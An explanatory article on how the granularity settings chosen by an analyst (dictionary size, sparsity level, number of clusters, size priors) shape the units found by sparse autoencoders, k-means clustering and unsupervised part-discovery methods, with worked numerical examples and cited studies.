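# How the Analyst's Choice of Granularity Shapes the Concepts That Decomposition Methods Find

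## What does an analyst decide when dividing a network's activity into concepts?

A decomposition method learns a limited set of units from data and describes the data as combinations or groups of those units. Neuroscientists use such methods to divide brain recordings into networks, and computer vision researchers use them to divide photographs of birds into heads, wings and tails. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what goes on inside neural networks, use them to divide a language or vision model's internal activity into concepts.

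Before running any of these methods, an analyst has to set how many units there can be, usually also how many of them can help describe any one item, and sometimes how large or long-lasting a unit should be. These settings shape the granularity of the result, meaning how coarse or fine its units are. This is often harmless, as when a shop sorts its customers into five groups rather than eight and only needs the groups to be useful. But interpretability researchers tend to hope that the units are the ones the network itself uses, so it matters a good deal how much of the result came from the settings.

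### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. This list is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. GPT-2 small, an old language model that researchers still use for experiments, produces a vector of 768 numbers at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads.

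Interpreting a network one artificial neuron at a time tends to fail, according to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in the small language model trained for the paper, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

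Suppose a network stores two features (properties that researchers take it to represent) along perpendicular directions, at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the network has lost no information, because rotating the axes gives each feature its own coordinate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this case from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Rotation cannot separate all the features in superposition. A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and anyone reading off one feature picks up a little of the others.

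Both explanations treat a feature as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis makes that assumption explicit. It holds that an activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is the strength with which that feature is present in the input. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of the vision model DINOv2, use a stricter version. They require far more directions than dimensions, with any two directions nearly perpendicular and only a few weights above zero on any one input. Whether a property that varies continuously, such as a date, fits on a single direction is a separate problem.

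The packing is possible because few features are present at once, a condition researchers call sparsity. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features, f₁ and f₂, in one dimension. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), independently, with probability p of being present. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². If each feature appears in one input in a hundred, the decoder is wrong on one input in ten thousand and recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. A purely linear decoder, with no cut-off at zero, recovers at most half of the variance, however rare the features are.

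### One objective, many methods

If the hypothesis holds, finding features means running the sum backwards, from the activations to the directions and weights that produced them. This is the problem of dictionary learning, which is much older than language models. Write D for the dictionary, a matrix with one column per unit, and z for the code, the list of weights with which the units combine to rebuild x. The method looks for the dictionary and the codes that minimise, over the whole dataset,

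‖x − Dz‖² + λS(z).

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows as the code uses more units or more total weight. The analyst picks λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error.

Without the sparsity penalty, the units would be close to arbitrary. An overcomplete dictionary, one with more units than the data has dimensions, generally allows infinitely many codes for the same x. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that even two units can be ambiguous: if both are always active together, an analyst can rotate the pair and reconstruct the data equally well. If mostly one is active at a time, most rotations make the codes less sparse, so the penalty favours the original pair. The penalty does not always select a single solution, however. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that several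 sparse codes can describe one input equally well even with a given dictionary, and that learning the dictionary at the same time adds to the ambiguity.

Fel and colleagues write a family of methods in this form, each with its own restriction on D or z. The simplest is k-means clustering, which sorts data points into K groups. Its dictionary consists of the K group centres, and its code must be all zeros except for a single 1. Multiplying D by such a code returns one column, so the reconstruction error is the squared distance from x to one centre. The best code therefore puts its 1 at the nearest centre, and the best centre for a group of points is their mean. The standard k-means algorithm alternates between these two steps. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) presents k-means as "1-sparse" dictionary learning. If the active unit could take any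 positive weight instead of exactly 1, it would represent a ray from the origin instead of a point, and faint and strong instances of the same pattern would land in the same group.

Relaxing the restriction on the code gives the other familiar methods. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) places k-means at the extremely sparse end and principal component analysis (PCA) at the dense end, with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which forbids negative numbers, in between. The table also includes archetypal analysis and the sparse autoencoders that most recent interpretability work relies on.

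| Method | What the analyst sets | Units active on one input | Restriction on the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Number of clusters | Exactly one, with weight one | None |
| PCA | Number of components, at most the number of dimensions | Generally all | Mutually perpendicular |
| NMF | Number of units | No set limit, moderately few in practice | No negative entries |
| Archetypal analysis | Number of archetypes | No set limit; the weights are non-negative and add up to one | Each is a weighted average of data points |
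| Sparse autoencoder, L1 or JumpReLU | Dictionary size and λ | Varies; the average depends on λ | Usually unit length |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK | Dictionary size and k | At most k | Usually unit length |

### Sparse autoencoders

Classical sparse coding solves a fresh optimisation problem for every input, which is slow when there are billions of inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with one pass through a small network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual form:

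- Encoder: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

The encoder computes a score for every unit and passes the scores through a function σ that sets most of them to zero. The decoder then sums the columns of W_dec, weighted by z, and those columns are the dictionary. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. Some designs add a term, L_aux, to revive units that have stopped firing. Researchers often call the units latents, which leaves open whether any of them matches a feature.

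Speed was only one attraction of SAEs. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a powerful iterative solver might recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the network cannot access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles one of the network's own layers, so it should be limited to roughly the features the network itself can access. The argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that later authors who took it up left it empirically untested.

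*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) observes that SAEs typically differ in their choice of nonlinearity, σ. This choice determines how the analyst controls L0, the average number of latents active on one input. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives the common versions of σ from a single optimisation problem, which is to find the non-negative code that minimises the sum of a penalty and half the squared distance to the raw scores.

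- If the penalty is λ times the sum of the weights (the L1 norm), the answer is to subtract λ from every score and set anything negative to zero. This is the function ReLU with a shift.
- If the penalty is λ times the number of non-zero weights, the answer is to leave every score above √(2λ) untouched and set the rest to zero. This is JumpReLU.
- If the rule is a flat limit of k non-zero weights, the answer is to keep the k largest positive scores. This is TopK.

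If four latents have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, and λ and k are both 2, the L1 version returns 3, 1, 0 and 0, while JumpReLU and TopK both return 5, 3, 0 and 0. All three keep the same two latents active, but the L1 version shrinks their values. On another input, with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, the L1 version and JumpReLU each keep three latents, while TopK still keeps two.

An L1 penalty gives only indirect control of L0, because the analyst has to pick λ and train the SAE before measuring it. L0 also depends on other settings, such as the number of latents. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small with the same penalty weight, and L0 rose from 35.2 in the smallest, with 768 latents, to 43.9 in the largest, with 98,304. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, which avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, but an analyst who wants a particular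 L0 still has to try several values of λ. TopK, which goes back to Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), lets the analyst set L0 in advance. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs during training, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

### Three choices, and what each can change

Every method in the table requires the analyst to choose a dictionary size, which is the number of units. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. Fel and colleagues chose 32,000 units for activations of 768 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features there are to find, and the size of a dictionary is not an estimate of that number. Shi and colleagues cite the makers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, as remarking that 30 million latents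 would not establish that there are 30 million features.

In SAEs, the analyst separately decides how many units are active at once by setting λ or k. Fel and colleagues allowed an average of eight per image patch. The choice of method fixes this number at one for k-means and at all of the units for PCA. An analyst who runs k-means can easily overlook having decided that every item belongs to exactly one kind, because they never enter a number for it.

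An analyst may also set a size prior, an assumption about how large, compact or long-lasting a unit should be. For example, a method for finding the parts of an object may penalise parts whose pixels spread far from their centre. A neuroscientist who computes correlations between brain regions over sixty-second windows will average over any pattern that lasts five seconds. K-means has a mild size prior built in, because using squared distance to a centre favours round groups of similar spread. Standard SAEs have no explicit size prior. Fel and colleagues measured the extent of their units only after training, by recording where in the image each one tended to fire. The units ranged from those tied to a few positions to those that fired almost evenly across the image. But an SAE normally describes one token or patch at one layer at a time, so the analyst has still fixed the size of what each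 unit helps describe, though not the size of the unit itself.

Some changes to a method's settings alter only the resolution. In PCA, adding an eleventh component leaves the first ten unchanged. Hierarchical clustering builds a tree of groups, and cutting the tree lower down splits existing groups without moving members between them. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, looks at first like the same kind of change.

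Other changes alter which units exist. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and use a single "blue square" latent. The nine latents do not simply subdivide the six, because "blue square" falls under both "blue" and "square". The two sets therefore do not form a tree, and the larger SAE has no latent for blue alone.

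A sparsity penalty favours a single latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square", because it reduces the number of active latents (L0) from two to one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, the L1 penalty for describing the blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents and √2, about 1.4, with the combined one. Dictionary size limits this tendency because combinations multiply. Ten attributes with three values each need 30 latents if ten may be active at once, and 59,049 if only one may be. Analysts therefore have to judge dictionary size and L0 together, and the choice of L0 alone can determine whether "blue" is a unit. A badly chosen L0 can also leave latents that mix several features. A size prior can rule out some units whatever the dictionary size and L0.

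### The claim at issue

The ambitious reading of this work is that decomposition methods can recover the model's own ontology, meaning the division of the world into kinds and properties that the network itself uses, rather than one imposed by an observer. Bricken and colleagues thought it natural to suppose that there is some "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones are built. They said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a hint that features have some existence of their own.

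Leask and colleagues turn the hope into something that researchers can test. They call a set of units canonical if it meets three requirements.

- **Unique.** There is one such set, without variants.
- **Complete.** The set contains every feature that an explanation of the network needs.
- **Atomic.** No unit divides into smaller ones.

In the example of colours and shapes, the six latents are complete and atomic. Without "triangle", they would no longer be complete. The nine combinations are complete but not atomic, since "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square".

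*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example of how a set of concepts can fail to be unique. Suppose an activation takes only two values, u and v, each half of the time. One account has two equally common concepts, c, which always produces u, and d, which always produces v. Another has a concept a, present three-quarters of the time, which produces u in two-thirds of its occurrences and v in the rest, and a concept b, present the remaining quarter of the time, which always produces v. Both accounts predict exactly the same data, but when v occurs, the first implies that d is present, while the second makes a and b equally likely. More observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. Choosing one requires an assumption about what concepts are like, such as that a concept always produces the same activation, and each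 decomposition method makes assumptions of this sort.

The network's concepts may also differ from those a sensible person would draw from the data. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with a single on-off neuron that has to predict the next token from four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the better network groups A and B together. A method that listed A and B as two concepts would misdescribe this network, even though they are distinct in the data. Shi and colleagues likewise argue that an SAE latent that merges two features is an error only relative to some stated target, and that the network itself may have merged them.

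Zhao notes that no general theorem proves that the features these methods recover are a model's unique and complete ontology. Evidence for or against this has to come from experiments. In many of them, researchers change one of the analyst's settings and check which features remain.

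## Is there a correct number of clusters?

K-means is the simplest case to study because a single number, k, sets the granularity. Suppose eight points lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25. With k = 1, the only centre is the mean, 12.5, and the error, which is the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre, is 834. With k = 2, the best groups are {0, 1, 4, 5} and {20, 21, 24, 25}, and the error falls to 34. With k = 3, one of these groups splits into two pairs, and the error is 18. With k = 4, there are four pairs and the error is 2. With k = 8, every point is its own centre and the error is 0.

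Two groups and four groups both look natural here. Minimising the error over k selects neither and instead gives eight groups of one point each, because placing a new centre on any point that lacks one always lowers the error. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, call a measure with this bias towards finer groupings "refinement-preferring". Dividing the error by its value at k = 1 makes it independent of the units of measurement but does not remove the bias.

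In *Clustering*, Ben-David (2018) calls clustering ill-defined because people usually want similar items to share a group and also want all the members of a group to be similar. If many points lie close together along a very long line, the first goal requires putting them all in one group, but the second requires cutting the line somewhere.

### Kleinberg's theorem

Kleinberg (2002) made the difficulty precise in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*. He defined a clustering function as one that takes the distances between all pairs of points in a finite set and returns a partition, which assigns each point to exactly one group. He considered three requirements for such a function.

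- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the partition, so it makes no difference whether the analyst measures in inches or metres.
- **Richness.** Every possible partition is the output for some set of distances.
- **Consistency.** If someone takes the function's output and shrinks distances within its groups, stretches distances between them, or both, the output stays the same.

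No clustering function meets all three. Suppose one did. By richness, it puts every point in its own group for some set of distances, d. That partition has no distances within groups, so by consistency the output stays the same if any of the distances in d increase. Now take any other set of distances, e, and multiply it by a number large enough that each distance exceeds its counterpart in d. The function must put every point in its own group for these scaled distances and, by scale invariance, for e as well. It therefore does so whatever the distances are, which contradicts richness.

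Sensible partitions run into the same conflict. Suppose that a function returns the two fours for some distances between our eight points and the four pairs for others. By consistency, it must return the fours whenever each four is compact enough and the two are far enough apart, and the pairs whenever each pair is tight enough and the pairs are far enough from each other. Now suppose that the fours meet the first condition and the pairs inside them are extremely tight, so the function returns the fours. If we enlarge the whole arrangement until neighbouring pairs are far enough apart to meet the second condition, pairs that were tight enough at the start will still be tight enough. The function must then return the pairs, even though only the scale has changed.

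A function that is both scale-invariant and consistent can therefore never return both a partition and a finer version of it. The theorem can be read as a result about granularity, because such a function cannot subdivide its groups when smaller ones would fit the data better.

Fixing k violates richness, because only partitions into k groups are possible. Single linkage repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest, and the property it violates depends on when the analyst stops it. Stopping at k groups preserves scale invariance and consistency. Stopping when the remaining gaps exceed 2 gives the four pairs, but gives eight single points if all the distances are multiplied by ten, so it violates scale invariance. Stopping when the gaps exceed a tenth of the largest distance in the data violates consistency. For the eight points this cut-off is 2.5, which gives the pairs.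 Moving the right-hand four another 10 units away raises the cut-off to 3.5 and merges the pairs into groups of four, even though the move only increased distances between groups.

K-means with a fixed k does worse than single linkage in this respect. It gives up richness and still lacks consistency, even on very well-separated data, according to Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn in *Clustering Redemption Beyond the Impossibility of Kleinberg's Axioms*.

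### Ways around the contradiction

Most replies to Kleinberg criticize the consistency axiom. Suppose a clustering function divides the points into two groups of four, and we then shrink the distances from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 5, and the matching distances on the right, almost to zero. The groups of four are no worse than before, but the pairs are now much better groups than they were. Consistency still requires the function to return the groups of four, because we have only shrunk distances within them.

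Ackerman and Ben-David avoid this by stating the axioms for measures of quality, which score a given partition, instead of for functions that choose one. Consistency then requires only that a helpful change never worsens a partition's score, so another partition may still improve more and overtake it. They prove that the three axioms are now compatible by giving a measure that satisfies them all, the relative margin. It takes one representative point from each group and divides every other point's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest. The score is the lowest average of these ratios that any choice of representatives gives, and lower is better. For the eight points, it is about 0.13 for the two groups of four and 0.25 for the four pairs. The analyst's choice of measure now determines the granularity.

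Fixing k also removes the contradiction if richness requires only that every partition into k groups be reachable. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, reports work along these lines by Correa-Morris, where single linkage, complete linkage and k-means all satisfy slightly redefined versions of the three axioms. Cohen-Addad and colleagues let k vary but require consistency only when the best k stays the same after the distances change. Single linkage then satisfies all the axioms. K-means does too if every point is more than 5.3 times as far from every other centre as from its own, and no group is more than 1.5 times the size of another.

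Another option is to drop the requirement of a single partition. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, prove that methods which return a tree of nested groups can satisfy close analogues of all three axioms. A tree for the eight points can contain both the fours and the pairs, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. But infinitely many such methods exist, and some pairs of them produce groups that cannot fit into any common tree. A tree also works only for groups that nest, and the colours and shapes in the earlier example do not.

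### Rules for choosing k

People who need one value of k usually run k-means for several values and compare the results. Under the elbow rule, they choose the point where the error stops falling steeply. Cohen-Addad and colleagues define this point as the k with the largest ratio between the error at k − 1 and the error at k. The rule depends on extra groups reducing the error much less once the real ones are in place, which is only partly true of nested data. It also has to exclude k = n, the number of points, because the error there is zero and the ratio is infinite.

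The silhouette compares a, a point's average distance to the others in its group, with b, its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the analyst picks the k with the highest average score. For the point 0 with k = 2, a is 3.3 and b is 22.5, so the score is 0.85. The rule favours compact groups, and because it needs at least two groups, it cannot show that the data have no clusters.

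The Calinski–Harabasz criterion divides the spread between groups by the spread within them, adjusting both for the number of groups, k. For n data points, the score is B/(k − 1) divided by W/(n − k), where B is the reduction in error relative to k = 1 and W is the remaining error. Like k-means, it works well when the groups are round.

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, compares the logarithm of the error with its average for random data that covers the same range but has no clusters. It can return k = 1, but the analyst has to decide what data without clusters would look like. As a simple illustration, eight evenly spaced points from 0 to 25 can stand in for the random data. Their error is about 128 at k = 2, 57 at k = 3 and 26 at k = 4. Dividing these by the errors of the original points gives the ratios in the table. The standard rule chooses the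 smallest k at which adding another cluster brings no clear improvement, which here is 2. Choosing the k with the highest ratio instead gives 4, after which the ratio stays level.

| Rule | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow (ratio of successive errors) | 24.5 | 1.9 | 9 | 2 |
| Silhouette | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 141 | 113 | 555 | 4 |
| Gap, simplified (ratio to evenly spaced points) | 3.8 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 2 or 4 |
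| Stability under resampling | Stable | Unstable | Stable | 2 or 4 |

All the rules reject three groups, which is reassuring, but they split over two and four.

The rules disagree on real data too. Absalom Bautista, Hrga and colleagues (2023), in *Ground truth clustering is not the optimum clustering*, took 24 small datasets that came with labelled groups and found the exact k-means optimum for each k within two of the labelled number, so the results can't be explained by the algorithm getting stuck on a worse solution. The silhouette was highest at the labelled number in 3 of 12 real datasets and 5 of 12 artificial ones, and Calinski–Harabasz in 5 and 3. In the classic iris data, which has measurements of flowers from three species, the silhouette is highest at two groups (0.68, against 0.55 at three) and Calinski–Harabasz is highest at three (560, against 513 at two). A mismatch with the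 labels does not prove a rule wrong. As Hennig points out, male and female are real categories, but the answers to an attitude survey may not separate men from women.

### What stability can detect

Choosing the number of clusters, k, by stability seems to avoid having to define a good cluster, since the analyst checks only whether the same groups come back. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure. For each k, the analyst makes many altered versions of the data, for instance by drawing random subsamples, then clusters each one and measures how much the results differ. One measure is the fraction of points that change groups after the best possible matching of labels. The analyst then picks the k with the smallest average difference, or instability. Instability tends to rise with k even in data without clusters, so many variants of the procedure divide it by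 its value on reference data before choosing k.

Von Luxburg's example of four clusters at the corners of a square shows the appeal of choosing k by stability. With k = 2, some samples give a horizontal split and others a vertical one. With k = 5, one of the four clusters must split, and which one depends on the sample. Only k = 4 gives the same groups each time.

The example depends on its symmetry, though. Von Luxburg describes a theorem by Ben-David and others about an idealised k-means that always finds the lowest possible error. As the sample grows, the method becomes perfectly stable at any k with a single best solution and remains unstable at any k where several solutions tie, regardless of whether k matches the number of clusters.

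A small change to the eight points can determine whether k = 3 passes the stability test. Suppose a large population has a tight clump at each point. With k = 3, splitting the left four clumps gives the same error as splitting the right four, so the choice depends on random variation in the sample and the result is unstable. If the last clump moves from 25 to 26, splitting the right four gives an error of 19.5, in the units of the original example, while splitting the left four gives 23.75. Every large sample then yields the same three groups, and k = 3 passes. Natural data rarely have exact symmetries, so with enough data almost any k would pass.

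Von Luxburg calls this result "distressing" but regards it as largely an artefact of the idealised setting. One reason is that instability can shrink to zero at different speeds for different values of k as the sample grows. Multiplying it by the square root of the sample size reveals these differences, which depend partly on where the boundaries between groups lie. When a boundary through a dense region shifts slightly, many points change groups. If k is too large, some boundary has to cut through a real cluster, so the result tends to be less stable. If k is too small, the boundaries can still run through the empty space between clusters. Stability can therefore help detect when k is too large, but it tends to miss when k is too small.

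Ordinary k-means also gets stuck in suboptimal solutions, which can help reveal that k is too large. When it is run with k = 3 on two well-separated one-dimensional Gaussian clusters, starting with at least one centre in each, about half of the runs split the first cluster and about half split the second. This disagreement shows that three clusters are too many. With k = 2 and one starting centre in each cluster, k-means reliably finds both. The proofs von Luxburg reports cover only simple cases like this one.

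Even a stable result can be meaningless. Hennig gives the example of points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. K-means with k = 2 cuts the rectangle across the middle nearly every time, although the data contain no groups.

### Defining a number or estimating one

Mixture models seem to offer the strongest case for a true number of clusters. They assume that each data point comes from one of several probability distributions, called components. If each component counts as a cluster, the number of clusters, k, is a property of the process that produced the data, and an analyst can try to estimate it. Analysts often do this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter.

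Hennig objects that real data never follow such a model exactly. If a cluster is slightly skewed, two Gaussians fit it better than one, and three fit it better still. With a large enough sample, each small improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for adding a component, so the estimated number of components grows without limit as data accumulate. This is awkward because statisticians normally expect more data to bring an estimate closer to the truth.

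A Dirichlet process mixture allows an unlimited number of components and infers from the data how many to use, so the analyst doesn't have to choose k. But it can overestimate the number even when its assumptions about the shape of the components are exactly right. Miller and Harrison showed this in 2013 with data from a single Gaussian and a model whose components were Gaussians of the correct width. As the sample grew, the model's probability of there being one cluster went to zero instead of one. Under the prior, small new clusters keep appearing as data arrive, and more data doesn't eliminate them because a tiny extra cluster that overlaps the main one hardly affects the fit. The choice of prior therefore still influences granularity, even when the analyst doesn't set k.

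Hennig concludes from considerations like these that each criterion for choosing k implicitly defines the best number of clusters rather than estimating a true one. The user has to decide which definition suits the application. Hennig does not think this makes clusters arbitrary. He thinks analysts can still let the data pick k, provided they first work out what they want a cluster to be.

Ben-David's examples show how the purpose can do this. Someone merging patient records from several hospitals must above all avoid treating two people as one. Someone dividing neighbourhoods into school districts needs groups of similar size. Someone predicting the spread of a fungus needs to group nearby plants together, however far the chain of neighbours extends. If the eight points were plants, there would be two groups if the fungus could jump a distance of 3 but not 15, and four if it could jump only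 1. The number then depends on both the plants and the fungus, and a researcher could be wrong about it.

### When the data fix the number

Hennig's objection concerns models that are slightly wrong, so k can still have a correct value when the model is exactly right. If the data come from a finite mixture of Gaussians, the number of components is a fact about their source, and a criterion such as BIC will recover it from a large enough sample. Those components may not deserve to be called clusters, since two equally common Gaussians of the same width form a single peak when their means are less than two standard deviations apart.

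Clear separation between groups helps even when the model is imperfect. One artificial dataset that Absalom Bautista and colleagues examined had two well-separated Gaussian groups. The exact k-means solution for k = 2 matched the labels perfectly, and the silhouette, Calinski–Harabasz and a third index were all best at k = 2. Round shape also matters, since k-means did no better than chance on a dataset of three interlocking spirals, even with the labelled k.

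Kuroda and colleagues prove more generally that every hierarchical method satisfying their axioms keeps all groups that are separated strongly enough. They measure separation by dividing the largest distance within a group by the smallest distance from a member to a non-member. How small this ratio must be depends on the method, and for any given group there is some method strict enough to leave it out. But for any finite collection of these methods, all of them will keep the groups whose ratio is low enough.

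The ratio is 1/3 for each pair among the eight points and 5/15, also 1/3, for each group of four. A method that applies the same threshold to groups of all sizes must therefore keep both levels or neither. The data support both levels equally well and give no reason to prefer one to the other.

This is a mild kind of dependence on the analyst, because going from two groups to four only subdivides what was there. When data are poorly separated, changing k can also group points that were previously apart. For eight evenly spaced points, 0 to 7, the best two groups are {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. The best three have sizes 3, 3 and 2 in some order, and in every order the middle group contains both 3 and 4, which were in different groups when k was two.

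## How do assumptions about size decide which parts of an object are found?

Computer vision researchers who divide photographs of birds, faces or flowers into parts must choose the number of parts, as users of k-means choose the number of clusters. Most also build in assumptions about how compact, large or common a part should be, and these can matter as much as the number.

In unsupervised part discovery, a network learns to divide objects into parts without labelled parts to learn from. The analyst sets K, the number of parts. For each position u in an image, the network outputs one share for each part and one for the background, and these K + 1 shares add up to 1. A position on a bird's throat might go 70 per cent to part 2 and 30 per cent to part 5. The share of position u that goes to part k is a_k(u), and the sum of these shares over the image is the part's area, A_k. All the images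 share the same K parts, so if part 2 covers one bird's head, it should cover the other birds' heads too.

Useless divisions can also take this form, so researchers train the network to minimise a weighted sum of penalties, called losses. *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* (Choudhury, Laina and colleagues, 2021) uses losses based on appearance rather than size. They penalise variation in features and in colour within a part, resemblance between different parts, and any change in the division when the image is warped or recoloured. The choice of K is left to the user, who might want each arm as a single part or want separate hands and fingers.

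They scored the results against human annotations using two measures. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a pixel's discovered part reduces uncertainty about its labelled part. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often the discovered and labelled parts agree on whether two pixels belong together, corrected for chance. Both measures give 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

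Choudhury and colleagues wrote that "the choice of these principles defines the nature of the parts", and their experiments support this. With K = 4, their method scored an NMI of 46.0 within the outlines of the birds in CUB, a dataset of about 11,800 photographs of 200 species. The score fell to 29.7 without the loss on features, but only to 38.5 without the loss on colour. Colour mattered more on fashion photographs, where the parts were hair, skin, upper garment and lower garment. The score there fell from 44.8 to 31.3 without the colour loss and to 40.3 without the feature loss.

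### Compact parts

Many methods add a loss on shape. The most common is the concentration loss, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Segmentation through Disentangling Appearance and Shape*, took over from an earlier method, SCOPS, to keep each part in one place. In its usual form it is

L_con = Σ_k Σ_u ‖u − c_k‖² a_k(u) / A_k,

where c_k is the average position of part k. Each part therefore contributes the mean squared distance of its pixels from its own centre. Liu and colleagues exempted the background, which surrounds the object and has no sensible centre, and used a separate loss to push it towards the edges of the image.

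This loss has a strong effect on long parts. Take a uniform strip of length L, thin enough that its width doesn't matter. Its centre is in the middle, and the mean squared distance from the centre is

(1/L) ∫ x² dx from −L/2 to L/2 = L²/12.

If we cut the strip in two and give each half its own part, the mean squared distance in each half is (L/2)²/12 = L²/48. The loss adds these values across parts, so the total falls from L²/12 to L²/24. The loss is therefore lower when two parts cover one long limb, even if the limb looks the same from end to end.

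Since the number of parts, K, is fixed, using an extra part in one place leaves one fewer for the rest of the object. Suppose K = 3 and an animal has a limb 12 units long, plus a head and a beak that lie end to end and are 2 units long each. Giving the limb, head and beak one part each produces a loss of 12 + ⅓ + ⅓, or about 12.7. Cutting the limb in half and merging the head with the beak reduces the loss to 3 + 3 + 1⅓, or about 7.3. The losses on appearance may favor the first division, in which case the outcome depends on how heavily the analyst weights each loss.

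The concentration loss also penalizes long, thin parts. The mean squared distance from the center of a rectangle with sides a and b is (a² + b²)/12, which is 2.7 for a 4 × 4 square and 21.4 for a 1 × 16 strip of the same area. This fits a complaint by Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, that the loss makes parts roughly square. The loss penalizes scattered parts too. Treating two small eyes a distance d apart as one part gives a mean squared distance of about d²/4, so the method can easily miss "eyes" or "petals" and instead find, for example, one eye and the skin around it.

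### Minimum size and frequency

A network can make the concentration loss very small by calling the whole image background. Xia, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Dual Representation Alignment*, prevented this with an area loss,

L_area = Σ_k 1 / (1 + A_k/α),

which includes the background as one of the parts. A part's term is 1 when the part is empty, ½ when its area equals α and 0.1 when its area is 9α. They describe α as prior knowledge that sets the expected minimum size of a part.

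Their network had to rebuild each image from descriptions of the parts in a shifted and rotated copy. On CUB with K = 4, it reached an NMI of 45.2. Without the area loss, it assigned nearly everything to the background and scored 1.8. Without the concentration loss, it sorted pixels by colour and scored 5.2. Some assumption about size was clearly necessary, but which one worked best depended on the score. When the researchers tried five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, ARI was highest at 0.1 and NMI at 0.3. The foreground-only versions of both scores were highest at 0.5, the value the researchers used.

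The area loss also requires every part to appear in every image. That is tolerable for four parts of a bird but not for PartImageNet, whose photographs range from snakes to cars. When Xia, Wu and colleagues used this loss in their method with K = 50, training collapsed and NMI fell from 55.1 to 1.9, because no object has all 50 parts.

They instead required each part to appear at least once in every group of G images, and each image to contain at least one part. G then controls how rare a part can be. If a part occurs in one image out of 20, a random group of 8 lacks it about two-thirds of the time, but a group of 64 lacks it only about 4 per cent of the time. On photographs of celebrities' faces, with K = 8, groups of 8 gave an NMI of 59.6. With groups of 32, the network made sunglasses and hands into parts instead of dividing the face further, and NMI dropped to 25.5. On PartImageNet, by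 contrast, NMI rose from 43.9 with groups of 16 to 55.1 with groups of 64.

A method that finds sunglasses as part of a face isn't obviously wrong. The face dataset's annotations mark only the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, so a method gets no credit for finding anything else. Choudhury and colleagues would exclude sunglasses for a different reason, because they count something as a part only if removing it would break the object.

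### Connected parts

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, argued that the concentration loss amounts to assuming that every part is a Gaussian blob of fixed spread. That suits birds better than plants, which have many leaves and irregular stems. They replaced it with total variation,

L_tv = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_u |∇a_k(u)|,

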